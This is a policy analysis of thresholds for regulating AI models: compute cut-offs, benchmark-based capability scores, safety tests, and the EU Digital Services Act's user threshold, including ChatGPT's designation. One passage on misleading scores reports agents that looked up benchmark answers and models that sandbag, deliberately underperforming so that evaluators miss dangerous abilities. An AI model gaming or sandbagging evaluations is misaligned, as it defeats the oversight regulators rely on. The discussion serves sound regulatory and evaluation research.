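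Checking whether an agent succeeds consistently requires repeated runs, which raise the cost. The same article cites an agent that succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single run, but on only 25% when it had to succeed in all of eight runs. Running everything in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* eight times would cost about $320,000. Evaluators can cut the computing for question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but for agent benchmarks the largest reduction so far is a factor of 2 to 3.5. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that total benchmarking costs have risen even though prices for AI use have fallen, probably because people want better models, which are larger and produce much longer chains of reasoning.

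### Turning benchmark scores into a cut-off

The AI Act allows a capability trigger. Annex XIII includes benchmarks and capability evaluations among the criteria the Commission must consider when it designates a model, but does not specify a benchmark or score. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) suggested how to fill this gap in *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

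The regulator starts by choosing the benchmarks. Under the Joint Research Centre proposal, they should be public and widely accepted, and should cover different general abilities. As a rule of thumb, none should cost more than $1,000 to run or take one skilled person more than three days. The regulator drops a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score. The proposed set has six:

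- MMLU-Pro asks questions on many subjects, with ten possible answers to each.
- GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes.
- MATH-level-5 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark.
- HumanEval tests simple programming.
- Small versions of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench test agents on software and machine-learning tasks.

The next step combines the scores. The regulator keeps a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It puts the columns on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by a measure of its spread. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret that sum as general capability:

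capability score = sum over benchmarks of weight × (model's score − average score) / spread

They tried this on 33 models with the first four benchmarks. They wrote each score as a fraction between 0 and 1, which reduced the formula to four multiplications and a subtraction.

To score a model, the regulator multiplies its GPQA-diamond result by 3.27, its MMLU-Pro result by 2.60, its MATH-level-5 result by 2.30 and its HumanEval result by 1.98, then adds the products and subtracts 5.25.

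Finally, the regulator chooses a reference model that it considers just capable enough to cover, and uses that model's score as the cut-off. The researchers chose GPT-4o as an illustration. Its four products, in the same order, are 1.44, 1.91, 1.09 and 1.79. Subtracting 5.25 from their sum gives a score of 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached the cut-off. The table shows six of the 33.

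| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Capability score | Reaches the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 55% | 66% | 88% | 1.83 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71% | 45% | 60% | 82% | 1.11 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 44% | 48% | 90% | 0.99 | Yes (reference) |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 42% | 56% | 87% | 0.94 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73% | 36% | 45% | 83% | 0.52 | No |
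| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 7% | 27% | 23% | −2.66 | No |

Some of these models meet either the capability cut-off or the EU's compute threshold, but not both. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is well above the compute threshold but misses the capability cut-off, while Qwen2.5-72B is below the compute threshold but reaches the cut-off. An agency using both tests would have reason to examine the Qwen model and perhaps to spend less time on Llama.

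Some evidence suggests that combined scores are the better guide to ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto developed the method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They found that a combined score separates models over a wider range than a single benchmark, on which strong models may all score near the maximum or weak ones may all be guessing. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the method also predicts performance more accurately than scaling laws based on compute or model size.

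However, the combined score explained only 69% of the variation between models in the trial. The remaining variation could include the specialised skills that overseers worry about most. The ranking was fairly stable, since removing any one benchmark reversed the order of only about 4% of pairs of models. Small changes can still decide whether a borderline model reaches the cut-off. Mistral Large, for example, would have reached it with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

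The choice of reference model affects the workload far more. Nine of the 33 models reached the cut-off with GPT-4o as the reference, but two would have reached it with o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and say the regulator should make the actual one. They recommend revising the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months.

To save money, the researchers would also stop testing weak models early. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The others would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and only those that did well enough would go on to HumanEval and the agent benchmarks. In the trial, the 65% rule would have eliminated 19 of the 33 models after one test. The researchers add that most developers already run MMLU-Pro, so the first test should cost them nothing extra.

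### A second trigger for named dangers

A model with modest general scores can still be good at helping with a cyberattack. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, therefore proposes a "dual-trigger" design. The EU would classify models by their general capabilities and by harmful behaviour in safety benchmarks.

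Because thorough safety testing is expensive, Vanschoren divides testing into two tiers. The first runs every general-purpose model through general benchmarks and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps with simulated users. A model that scores below the capability cut-off and raises no concern in the quick tests normally needs no more testing. The second tier uses benchmarks for specific dangers, such as weapons and hacking. It covers models above the cut-off and any model intended for high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, whatever its general scores.

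Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are less mature than general ones. He cites a survey of 144, but many cover very specific problems, and many include AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Tests for hacking are fairly well developed, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. He also expects fixed tests to miss some dangers, so experts would still have to probe models by hand.

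The two-tier order could exclude some of the models that the second trigger is meant to find. Suppose a developer sells a small model as a homework helper, and it is unusually good at designing pathogens. Its general scores are low, it behaves well in the quick tests, and its intended use is not high-risk, so it would never take a weapons test. A regulator could reduce this gap by adding short biology and hacking tests to the first tier. *StealthBench* cost about $43 per model, so price need not be an obstacle, though a cheap test may still miss dangerous models.

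The EU's code of practice already lets developers use light-weight benchmarks to skip further testing of some models. A developer can treat a new model as similarly safe to an older reference model if all its scores on the relevant benchmarks are no higher, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no other difference likely to increase the risk materially. This rule is stricter than a weighted average, in which a low mathematics score can cancel out a high programming score. Its reliability still depends on which benchmarks the developer chooses.

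### What each threshold is for

Koessler and colleagues recommend capability thresholds as the trigger for more safeguards. By this they mean thresholds like those in company policies, which concern dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously. The general score that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose is more like compute in its purpose, which is to identify models that deserve a closer look. It would be a poor basis for stopping a release because it does not show which harm a model could cause.

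A risk threshold limits harm directly. In the British nuclear industry, for example, the yearly risk of death to a member of the public per plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A regulator would decide how much risk to accept, trace the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and work out how capable the model could become before the risk exceeded that limit.

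Suppose a regulator will accept at most $100 million a year in extra damage from cybercrime. The regulator estimates that 2,000 criminals would use a model, that each would attempt ten attacks a year, and that a successful attack would cost the victim $50,000. If all 20,000 attacks succeeded, the damage would be $1 billion. The model can therefore raise the success rate by at most ten percentage points before it needs more safeguards. The capability threshold is the score on a hacking test at which experts expect a rise of that size. If there were 20,000 criminals, the limit would be one percentage point.

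The example shows why Koessler and colleagues do not want to rely on risk estimates alone, since nobody knows the number of criminals to within a factor of ten. But the calculation makes the assumptions visible and lets a regulator compare different dangers in the same units. Without it, a company setting its thresholds might unknowingly accept far more risk from hacking than from persuasion. Companies would also have an incentive to underestimate risks, which is one reason for regulators to set the limits and check the estimates.

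### Why scores can mislead

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, and some are faulty from the start. The website of Princeton University's *HAL*, the leaderboard that Kapoor and colleagues built, now describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, as solved. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on it after the team changed the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps) and corrected a few grading errors by hand. Anyone applying a cut-off to the earlier score would have seriously underestimated the model. Errors can also inflate the scores of weak agents. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of another benchmark.

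The Joint Research Centre proposal's rule for retiring benchmarks may be too slow. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspect that HumanEval no longer separates the leading models, but the rule would keep it because the top three scores in their trial were between 94% and 97%. Replacing such tests with harder ones will make screening more expensive, because the harder ones are often agent benchmarks, which cost more to run.

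Even a sound benchmark can give a misleading score if the testing method does not suit the model. DeepSeek-V3 came fifth in the trial, but R1, its further-trained version, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their test setup for R1 as broken and present the whole trial as a proof of concept. In regular use, an error like this would cause screening to miss a model. Raising the reasoning effort would not reliably fix the problem, since Kapoor and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy in most runs.

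For full evaluations, the EU's code asks developers to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, for example by adjusting its prompts, tools and computing time, or by fine-tuning it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this duty with the published practices of eight developers, such as setting flexible limits on text length in hacking tests and giving a model five attempts at a task. A cheap screen cannot adapt to each model so closely because it uses a standard procedure, which makes scores comparable but will underestimate some models.

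Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Kapoor and colleagues inspected the records of their runs and found agents that had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. This can inflate a score and lead to a needless review. Deliberately scoring low, which evaluators call sandbagging, worries overseers more because it can hide a dangerous model. The EU's code calls for evaluators to minimise this risk.

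The safeguards in the Joint Research Centre proposal mostly deal with sandbagging by developers. The proposal bars developers from training a model on the test questions, and low scores would damage their reputation. If the regulator gets a much better result with the same methods, the regulator's result counts. But the risk to a developer's reputation would not deter a model that underperformed on its own initiative, and repeating the test with the same methods might produce the same low score. Detecting this kind of underperformance would take the more intensive methods of a full evaluation.

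Test results also arrive later than compute estimates, because nobody can test the final model until training ends. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full capabilities better only once it is on the market. Developers can test unfinished versions, but *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a warning that testing many of them may cost more than the training itself. Developers can also forecast a model's scores from smaller models in the same family, using the method of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, which assumes that a family's abilities grow consistently with scale. A forecast could help an agency plan its reviews, but it would not reveal an unexpected ability.

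### A screening example with 200 models

Suppose developers release 200 new models in a year and ten warrant full review. A full review takes 20 staff-days, and for simplicity we assume it always identifies a dangerous model. Checking a model's compute takes half a day. Thirty models exceed the compute threshold, including nine of the ten that warrant review. The agency can then run a one-day benchmark check on each of the other 170. This check flags ten models, including the one that warrants review but fell below the compute threshold.

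| Procedure | Calculation | Staff-days | Missed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every model | 200 × 20 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Check compute, then review 30 | 200 × 0.5 + 30 × 20 | 700 | 1 |
| Check compute, run benchmarks on the other 170, then review 40 | 700 + 170 × 1 + 10 × 20 | 1,070 | 0 |

The benchmark check and the ten reviews that follow it take 370 staff-days and find one additional dangerous model. Fully reviewing the 170 models instead would find the same one but take 3,400 staff-days. Using both screens takes just over a quarter of the time needed to review every model.

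This saving depends on how long the benchmark check takes. The Joint Research Centre proposal allows up to three staff-days for each benchmark, so running all six could take 18 staff-days.

| Staff-days per benchmark check | Total staff-days | Saving compared with reviewing every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,070 | 73% |
| 3 (one benchmark at the limit) | 1,410 | 65% |
| 9 (three benchmarks at the limit) | 2,430 | 39% |
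| 18 (six benchmarks at the limit) | 3,960 | 1% |

At 18 days, the check takes almost as long as a full review, so it saves little time. But much of the three days would be spent setting up the benchmark, which the agency needs to do only once. The AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, already includes most of the proposed benchmarks. Ending the check after the first test for weak models would save more time. A check of about one day per model is therefore plausible, but only for an agency that has automated most of the work.

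The benchmarks must also be able to detect whatever makes the missed model dangerous. They would probably catch a small model with strong general abilities, but not one whose only unusual skill was designing pathogens. In that case, the agency would use the 370 staff-days and still miss the model.

The agency could also run the benchmark check on the 30 models that passed the compute threshold. Twenty-one of them do not warrant review, and reviewing those takes 420 staff-days. Checking all 30 would take 30 staff-days, and clearing two models would save more time than that. The EU's procedure for rebutting the presumption of systemic risk already lets a provider offer benchmark results as evidence for clearing its model. The check could mistakenly clear one of the nine dangerous models, so the agency should demand stronger evidence to clear a model than to flag one.

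## Screening by number of users: the EU's rules for very large online platforms

Compute and test scores don't measure how many people use a model, and a small model can have far more users than a large one. The EU already uses audience size to regulate online services. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers social networks, marketplaces, search engines and similar services, puts its heaviest duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law calls them very large online platforms and very large online search engines. The European Commission designated the first of them in April 2023, so this threshold has been in use longer than any of the AI thresholds.

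### How a service gets on the list

The threshold is 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level. So far the population has grown by 2.7 million, or less than 1%, according to the Commission's review of the threshold, *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). Cheaper computing does not bring more services over the threshold, because a service can cross it only by attracting users.

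Since February 2023, platforms and search engines have had to calculate their average number of monthly users in the EU themselves and publish it every six months. The European Commission and national regulators can ask how a company arrived at its figure. Once the Commission designates a service, the company has four months to comply with the extra duties. The Commission revokes the designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

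A designated service must assess and reduce the risks it poses in areas including illegal content, minors, elections and users' well-being. According to EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, the service must also undergo independent audits, offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, publish an archive of its ads, share data with researchers and explain its algorithms to regulators.

### A fee that pays for the staff

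Each year the Commission estimates what it will cost to supervise the designated services the next year and divides that amount among the companies that run them. Euronews (2025) reports that a company's share depends on its number of users but cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the previous year. A company with a profit of €2 billion would pay at most €1 million, and one that made a loss would presumably pay nothing. An AI developer can have many users and still lose money, so a fee on AI companies would need a different cap, such as a share of revenue.

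The Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 to cover its work in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, according to the European Commission's *Overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission's tasks* (2026). It recruited 80 people in 2025, later in the year than planned. New and existing staff together did about 138 full-time equivalents of work on tasks that the fee covers. About half the money spent went on staff and the rest on outside expertise, software and other support, including €5 million for help from the EU's intellectual property office. The Commission will take the surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027.

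The 138 full-time equivalents work out to almost six for each of the 24 services on the list at the end of 2025. The AI Office's safety unit, with about 40 people, would have little more than one per model if it oversaw 30 models. The fee probably explains much of this difference, though the late recruitment shows that hiring takes time even when there is money for it.

### The record since 2023

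The European Commission designated 19 services in April 2023. By November 2026 it had added ten and removed one, leaving 28 on its list. The list grew 47% in three and a half years, whereas Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will more than double in two years. Even so, the Commission has designated more services than it estimated when it proposed the law.

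The Commission opened 19 formal proceedings by the end of 2025 and, according to its list, four more in 2026. It has issued three fines totaling €870 million.

| Service | Designated | Proceedings opened | Fined | Months from opening to fine | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | April 2023 | December 2023 | December 2025 | Almost 24 | €120 million |
| Temu | May 2024 | October 2024 | May 2026 | 19 | €200 million |
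| AliExpress | April 2023 | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 | €550 million |

The first fine came more than two and a half years after the first designations, but some companies made concessions sooner. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of the video app, and announced that it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the disputed features within two days, and the Commission accepted its binding commitments in August. An overseer of AI models would need to act that quickly, because many models will have a successor before a two-year case ends.

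The Commission has also had to choose which of the 28 services it covers to focus on. Twelve have faced formal proceedings. For most of the others, the list records requests for information, and for Wikipedia it records nothing after the designation in 2023. Wikipedia has 151 million monthly users, more than X or TikTok. The threshold put all these services in the same group, so officials evidently used other signs of risk to decide where to spend their time.

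### Disputes over the count

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own goods but counts as an online platform only because it also lets other companies sell through its site. Zalando put its audience at about 30 million, based on the value of those companies' sales, while the Commission counted more than 83 million, as Retail Insight Network reports. Zalando challenged its designation as a very large online platform, and the EU's General Court ruled against it in September 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation*, 2025).

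The judges reasoned that Zalando could not tell which users had seen other companies' products, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen some (Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge*). The company therefore bears the consequences of poor records. Zalando now reports 74.5 million users for its retail business and 26.8 million for other companies' content. If the Commission used the second figure, Zalando would be well below the threshold.

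Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal, and complained that without a common way to count users the law applies unevenly. The complaint has some merit, since companies near the threshold have a reason to choose whichever method gives a lower number. Roblox, a gaming platform, reports 46.6 million users, and the pornography site XNXX is listed at exactly 45 million. A slightly narrower definition of a user could have kept either one off the list. However, the Commission does not have to accept a company's figure, and it determined for itself that the pornography site Pornhub had an audience above 45 million.

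Amazon brought a second challenge, which the General Court heard in June 2025. Its store remains on the list. Since Amazon reports 181 million monthly users, it would have much less to gain than Zalando from disputing its user count.

The supervisory fee led to a separate dispute. To divide the costs, the Commission counted users with its own common method and data from outside firms. Meta and TikTok argued that the method was flawed and made their fees disproportionate, and in September 2025 the General Court annulled their fee decisions for 2023 on procedural grounds. The Commission had set out the method in its decisions on individual companies, when it should have used a delegated act, a form of legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court accepted that the Commission may use a common method, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains, and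 temporarily kept the fees in force. The Commission appealed, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026).

By March 2026, eleven court cases about fees were pending, although every company had paid its latest bill on time. A legislature that wanted to screen AI models by number of users could avoid some of this litigation by specifying in the law how to count them.

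### Harmful services with smaller audiences

A service with fewer than 45 million users must still follow the DSA's general rules, but national regulators supervise it. In May 2025 the Commission ended its designation of Stripchat, a pornography site, because its audience had fallen below the threshold. The extra duties stopped applying four months later. On the same day it ended the designation, the Commission opened proceedings against Stripchat and three larger pornography sites for suspected failures to protect children, and in March 2026 it issued preliminary findings against all but one of the larger sites. The Commission therefore released Stripchat from the strictest duties while suspecting it of a serious breach. The old case continues, but the regulator in Cyprus, where Stripchat's provider is established, is now mainly responsible for overseeing the site's later conduct.

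Germany gives some idea of national regulators' workload. According to heise online's *DSA Report*, its regulator received 3,321 submissions in 2025, 2,033 of which alleged breaches of the DSA. The regulator acted on 1.3% of complaints in its first year, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), from the advertising news site PPC Land. That low share does not prove neglect, because complaints can be unfounded or concern a company that another authority supervises.

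The fee widens the difference in attention because it pays only for work connected with the largest services and the system around them. In 2025 the Commission spent another €3 million from the EU budget on staff for its remaining DSA work. That work included supporting enforcement against smaller services, writing reports and monitoring national laws, so at most an eighth of the Commission's DSA staff spending can have gone to smaller services.

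In its 2025 review, the Commission concluded that the threshold was well calibrated to capture services that may cause systemic harm. It cited the variety of services it had designated and its quick designation of the shopping platforms Shein and Temu, neither of which ran a marketplace in the EU when the law was adopted. This is evidence that the threshold catches fast-growing services, but it is weak evidence about the services the threshold misses. The Commission would have to examine a sample of smaller services to find out how many pose comparable risks.

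### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot on the list (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold. Microsoft's Bing has 119 million and Google Search has 364 million.

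The Commission was slow to decide, taking ten months after OpenAI reported a number of users far above the threshold in October 2025. *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025) gives that number as 120.4 million for ChatGPT's search feature alone, so the total for the chatbot was presumably higher. The Commission had aimed to decide by the end of March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*. It had designated Shein about two months after Shein reported its number.

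Most of the difficulty was probably in defining what kind of service a chatbot is. The DSA's strictest duties apply only to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, and to search engines. A chatbot writes an answer instead of returning a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the law should classify a service by what it does for its users, which would make a chatbot a search engine. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a hybrid service that responds to prompts, including by searching the web. By that reasoning, a chatbot that never searched the web might stay outside the rules however many people used it.

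ChatGPT's extra duties apply from January 2027, more than 14 months after OpenAI reported the 120.4 million users. Grok came under scrutiny earlier because it is built into X, which was already on the list. The Commission opened an investigation into the chatbot in January 2026 over risks such as manipulated sexual images, and did not have to decide whether Grok was a search engine or count its users.

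#### Two laws for one product

The AI Act's duties apply to a model, while the DSA's apply to the service through which people use it. The AI Act's code of practice concentrates on dangers such as hacking and manipulation, but the DSA will require OpenAI to assess ChatGPT's effects on children, elections and users' health, among other things. OpenAI will also have to publish an archive of the advertisements it shows. Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* adds that outside researchers gain a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

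The two risk assessments will partly overlap. Both could cover manipulation of voters, for example, and the same filter or refusal training might be the main safeguard in each. If the officials responsible for the two laws shared test results, they could avoid examining that safeguard twice. They would still need both assessments, because a model can pass a test of whether it helps with weapons but give bad advice to a distressed teenager.

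The designation also leaves a gap between the two laws. It covers ChatGPT but not other companies' products built on the same models. If twenty companies each ran a chatbot with 5 million users on one OpenAI model, they could have up to 100 million users between them, and none would reach the DSA's threshold. If the model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, it would not be presumed to have systemic risk under the AI Act either, unless the Commission counted the model's users across all those products.

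### A reach trigger for AI models

The AI Act already allows the Commission to consider how many users a model has. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex also lists the number of registered end-users, but sets no threshold. Both counts are only factors for the Commission to weigh, and nobody has to report them routinely.

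*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another outside study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to collect user numbers. The concern is that biases and errors that do little harm to one user may add up across millions. The study counts only people who interact with a model directly, such as by typing a question to a chatbot. It leaves out people who only read an article the chatbot wrote, since otherwise nearly every internet user would count.

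Whoever gives people access to a model would report on it, whether that is the developer, a cloud company that hosts it or an employer that runs it for its staff. Each month they would send the authority three numbers for every general-purpose model they offer:

- registered users who sent more than a set number of requests through an app or website;
- internet addresses that did the same without registering;
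- customers who did so through an API, the connection that lets other software use a model.

The minimum number of requests should be more than one, to leave out people who tried the model once, but low enough to include casual users. The authority would then add up the figures for each model across everyone who offers it.

The proposal has two thresholds. The first applies to a provider's total users across all its models, and any provider above it must report, regardless of the company's size. Röttger and colleagues expect this threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would bring in hundreds of providers. Above the second, which they expect to be in the millions, a model's reach becomes a reason to consider it a systemic risk.

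Nobody can yet set either threshold well, because there is little public information on how many people in the EU use each model. Röttger and colleagues would therefore start the reporting several months before fixing the thresholds. The authority could then lower the first threshold until it captured, say, 90% of all use, and set the second to cover only the most widely used models. This would let an agency choose thresholds its staff can handle before any duties depend on them. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act permits such a reporting duty.

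Handling the reports would take the agency little work. If 300 providers each offered ten models, it would receive 3,000 lines of data a month, and a simple program could add them up. The reviews would take much more work. Röttger and colleagues warn that covering models because of their reach would require expertise in social harms as well as in dangerous capabilities, which could strain a small agency.

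### Users that nobody can count

A platform such as TikTok runs on its company's own servers, so one company has the records of everyone who uses it. An AI model can reach people through many companies, and some of them have no records to report. The table shows a hypothetical open-weight model with 6 million users in the EU. In this example, a provider must report if it has more than 5,000 users, and the authority considers a model's reach a risk above 5 million users.

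| How people use the model | Users | Do they appear in the reports? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chat site | 1.5 million | Yes |
| A shopping assistant that uses a cloud company's API | 3 million | Yes, if the assistant's maker reports them |
| Copies on the servers of 500 firms, with 1,000 staff each | 0.5 million | No, because each firm is too small to report |
| A phone app that runs the model offline | 1 million | No, unless the app sends usage data to its maker |

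The reports would show 4.5 million users, so the authority would miss the model. If the shopping assistant's maker also failed to report, the authority would see little more than the developer's own 1.5 million, because the cloud company would count the maker as a single customer. Röttger and colleagues recognise that API figures alone can be far too low, so they also want app makers to report. They leave out people who run a model only for themselves because they expect this group to be too small to matter. That seems reasonable now, but it would become a weakness if phones and laptops routinely came with capable models installed.

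Download counts cannot show how many people use a model, because one firm can download it once and serve a million people, while a single enthusiast can download it ten times. Röttger and colleagues add that download figures cannot be limited to the EU, and that companies could manipulate some of the other public signs of popularity. They also reject surveys, because most people do not know which version of a model they are using.

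The Zalando judgment suggests a partial remedy, which is to count all of a company's customers as users of an AI feature if the company cannot say which of them used it. That would encourage companies to keep records, but it would not help with an offline app whose maker has gone out of business, or with model weights that people copy and pass to one another.

The users of a closed model are much easier to count than those of an open-weight model, because people can use the closed model only through its developer's servers and a few cloud companies. If a threshold were based on the number of users, a closed model would therefore be more likely to cross it than an open-weight model with just as many users, and developers of open-weight models would gain an unintended exemption.

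Even a perfect user count would come late, because a model has no users before release, and the DSA's six-month averages add further delay. A threshold based on user numbers also cannot identify a model that is dangerous in the hands of a few people. A little-known model used to design a pathogen might have only a few hundred monthly users.

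## Keeping the covered group small as training runs grow

The EU's threshold of 45 million users can stay the same for years because the EU's population barely changes. Training compute, however, keeps growing because, as Erben and colleagues explain, developers use more chips, faster chips and longer training runs.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that about seven new models a year will have at least a third of the compute of the largest run so far, about 15 will have at least a tenth, and about 22 will have at least a thirtieth. So each time the compute of the largest run triples, roughly seven more new models a year exceed a fixed threshold. If that compute grows fivefold a year, it triples about every eight months, and the annual number of new models above the threshold rises by around ten each year. The paper's median totals for models above 10^25 FLOP imply a similar rise,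 with 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

As training runs grow, an overseer can keep the covered group small by raising the threshold from time to time, defining it as a fraction of the largest training run, or covering only the k highest-ranked models.

### Raising the number by decision

The EU can change its 10^25 FLOP threshold without passing a new law. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". Like recital 111, the article cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since the same ability then takes less compute, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, since more companies can then afford a given amount of compute. The Commission could also shrink the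 covered group by arguing that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the most advanced models.

Before the duties took effect, France asked the Commission to update the threshold and the other criteria by 2 August 2025, according to a government document reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). By July, Germany was also pressing for a higher threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the two governments wanted to ease the burden on local firms, a reason that would apply even if the AI Office had more than enough reviewers. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred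 to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules.

According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass it within months.

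The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the changes did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The amended text on the AI Act Service Desk site still sets the threshold at 10^25. Uuk summarises meetings of the AI Board, where national governments are represented, and of the Act's Advisory Forum in November 2026, and mentions no plan to change the number. As of December 2026, the threshold therefore appears unchanged since lawmakers agreed on it in 2023.

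Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the current one also covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In mid-2025, only two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list were above 10^26, so the change would have shrunk the covered group drastically. Kumar and Manning expect 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, slightly more than the 77 they expect above 10^25 by the end of 2026, so the increase would delay the group's growth by only about two years.

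The Joint Research Centre study therefore proposes a review twice a year. The authority would consult technical experts on how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient algorithms have become. Since the largest training run roughly doubles in size every six months, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run will be about a twentieth of it by the next review. Erben and colleagues propose that the authority allow for this growth when it sets the threshold.

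Under the proposal, the authority would also publish projected ranges for future thresholds, because a training run usually takes two to six months and developers need to know what rules will apply when it ends. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, an authority with a threshold of 10^26 in January would project about 2.1 × 10^26 for July and 4.5 × 10^26 for the following January. The projections would not bind the authority, which might have to respond to a sudden breakthrough.

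Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. Such a body could react sooner than one that met on fixed dates, and its staff would build up experience, but developers would have less certainty. Fixed dates, however, let companies time their training runs around them.

EU procedure may be too slow for either arrangement. The European Parliament and the member states have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by another three. The largest training run may have doubled again by then. A single delegated act setting a schedule or a formula would avoid repeating the delay, if Article 51 allows the Commission to replace a number with a formula.

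### A fraction of the largest run

A relative threshold rises as the largest models grow, without a new decision each time. In the version Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period, and the rule then covers any new model in that period with at least a tenth of that model's compute. Their median forecast is that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

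The relative rule would cover about 15 new models each year, whereas the figure of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP is the running total at the end of 2028. Comparing the two would greatly exaggerate the relative rule's benefit. In 2028 alone, the relative rule would cover about 15 new models and the EU's fixed rule 48. If every model kept its duties permanently, four years of the relative rule would cover about 60 models in total.

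The group stays much smaller if the duties attached to a model end when it falls below the moving threshold. If the record grows fivefold a year, a model that matches it at release falls below the threshold, a tenth of the record, after about 17 months. A model that barely qualifies drops out almost at once. If models start at points spread evenly between those extremes on a logarithmic scale, they stay covered for a little under nine months on average. With 15 new models a year, the rule would then cover about 11 at a time.

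The table applies a one-tenth threshold to five real models, using the compute estimates given earlier. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a new model then raises the record fivefold, to 2.5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2.5 × 10^26.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Covered at first? | Covered after fivefold growth? | Above the EU's 10^25? |
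|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
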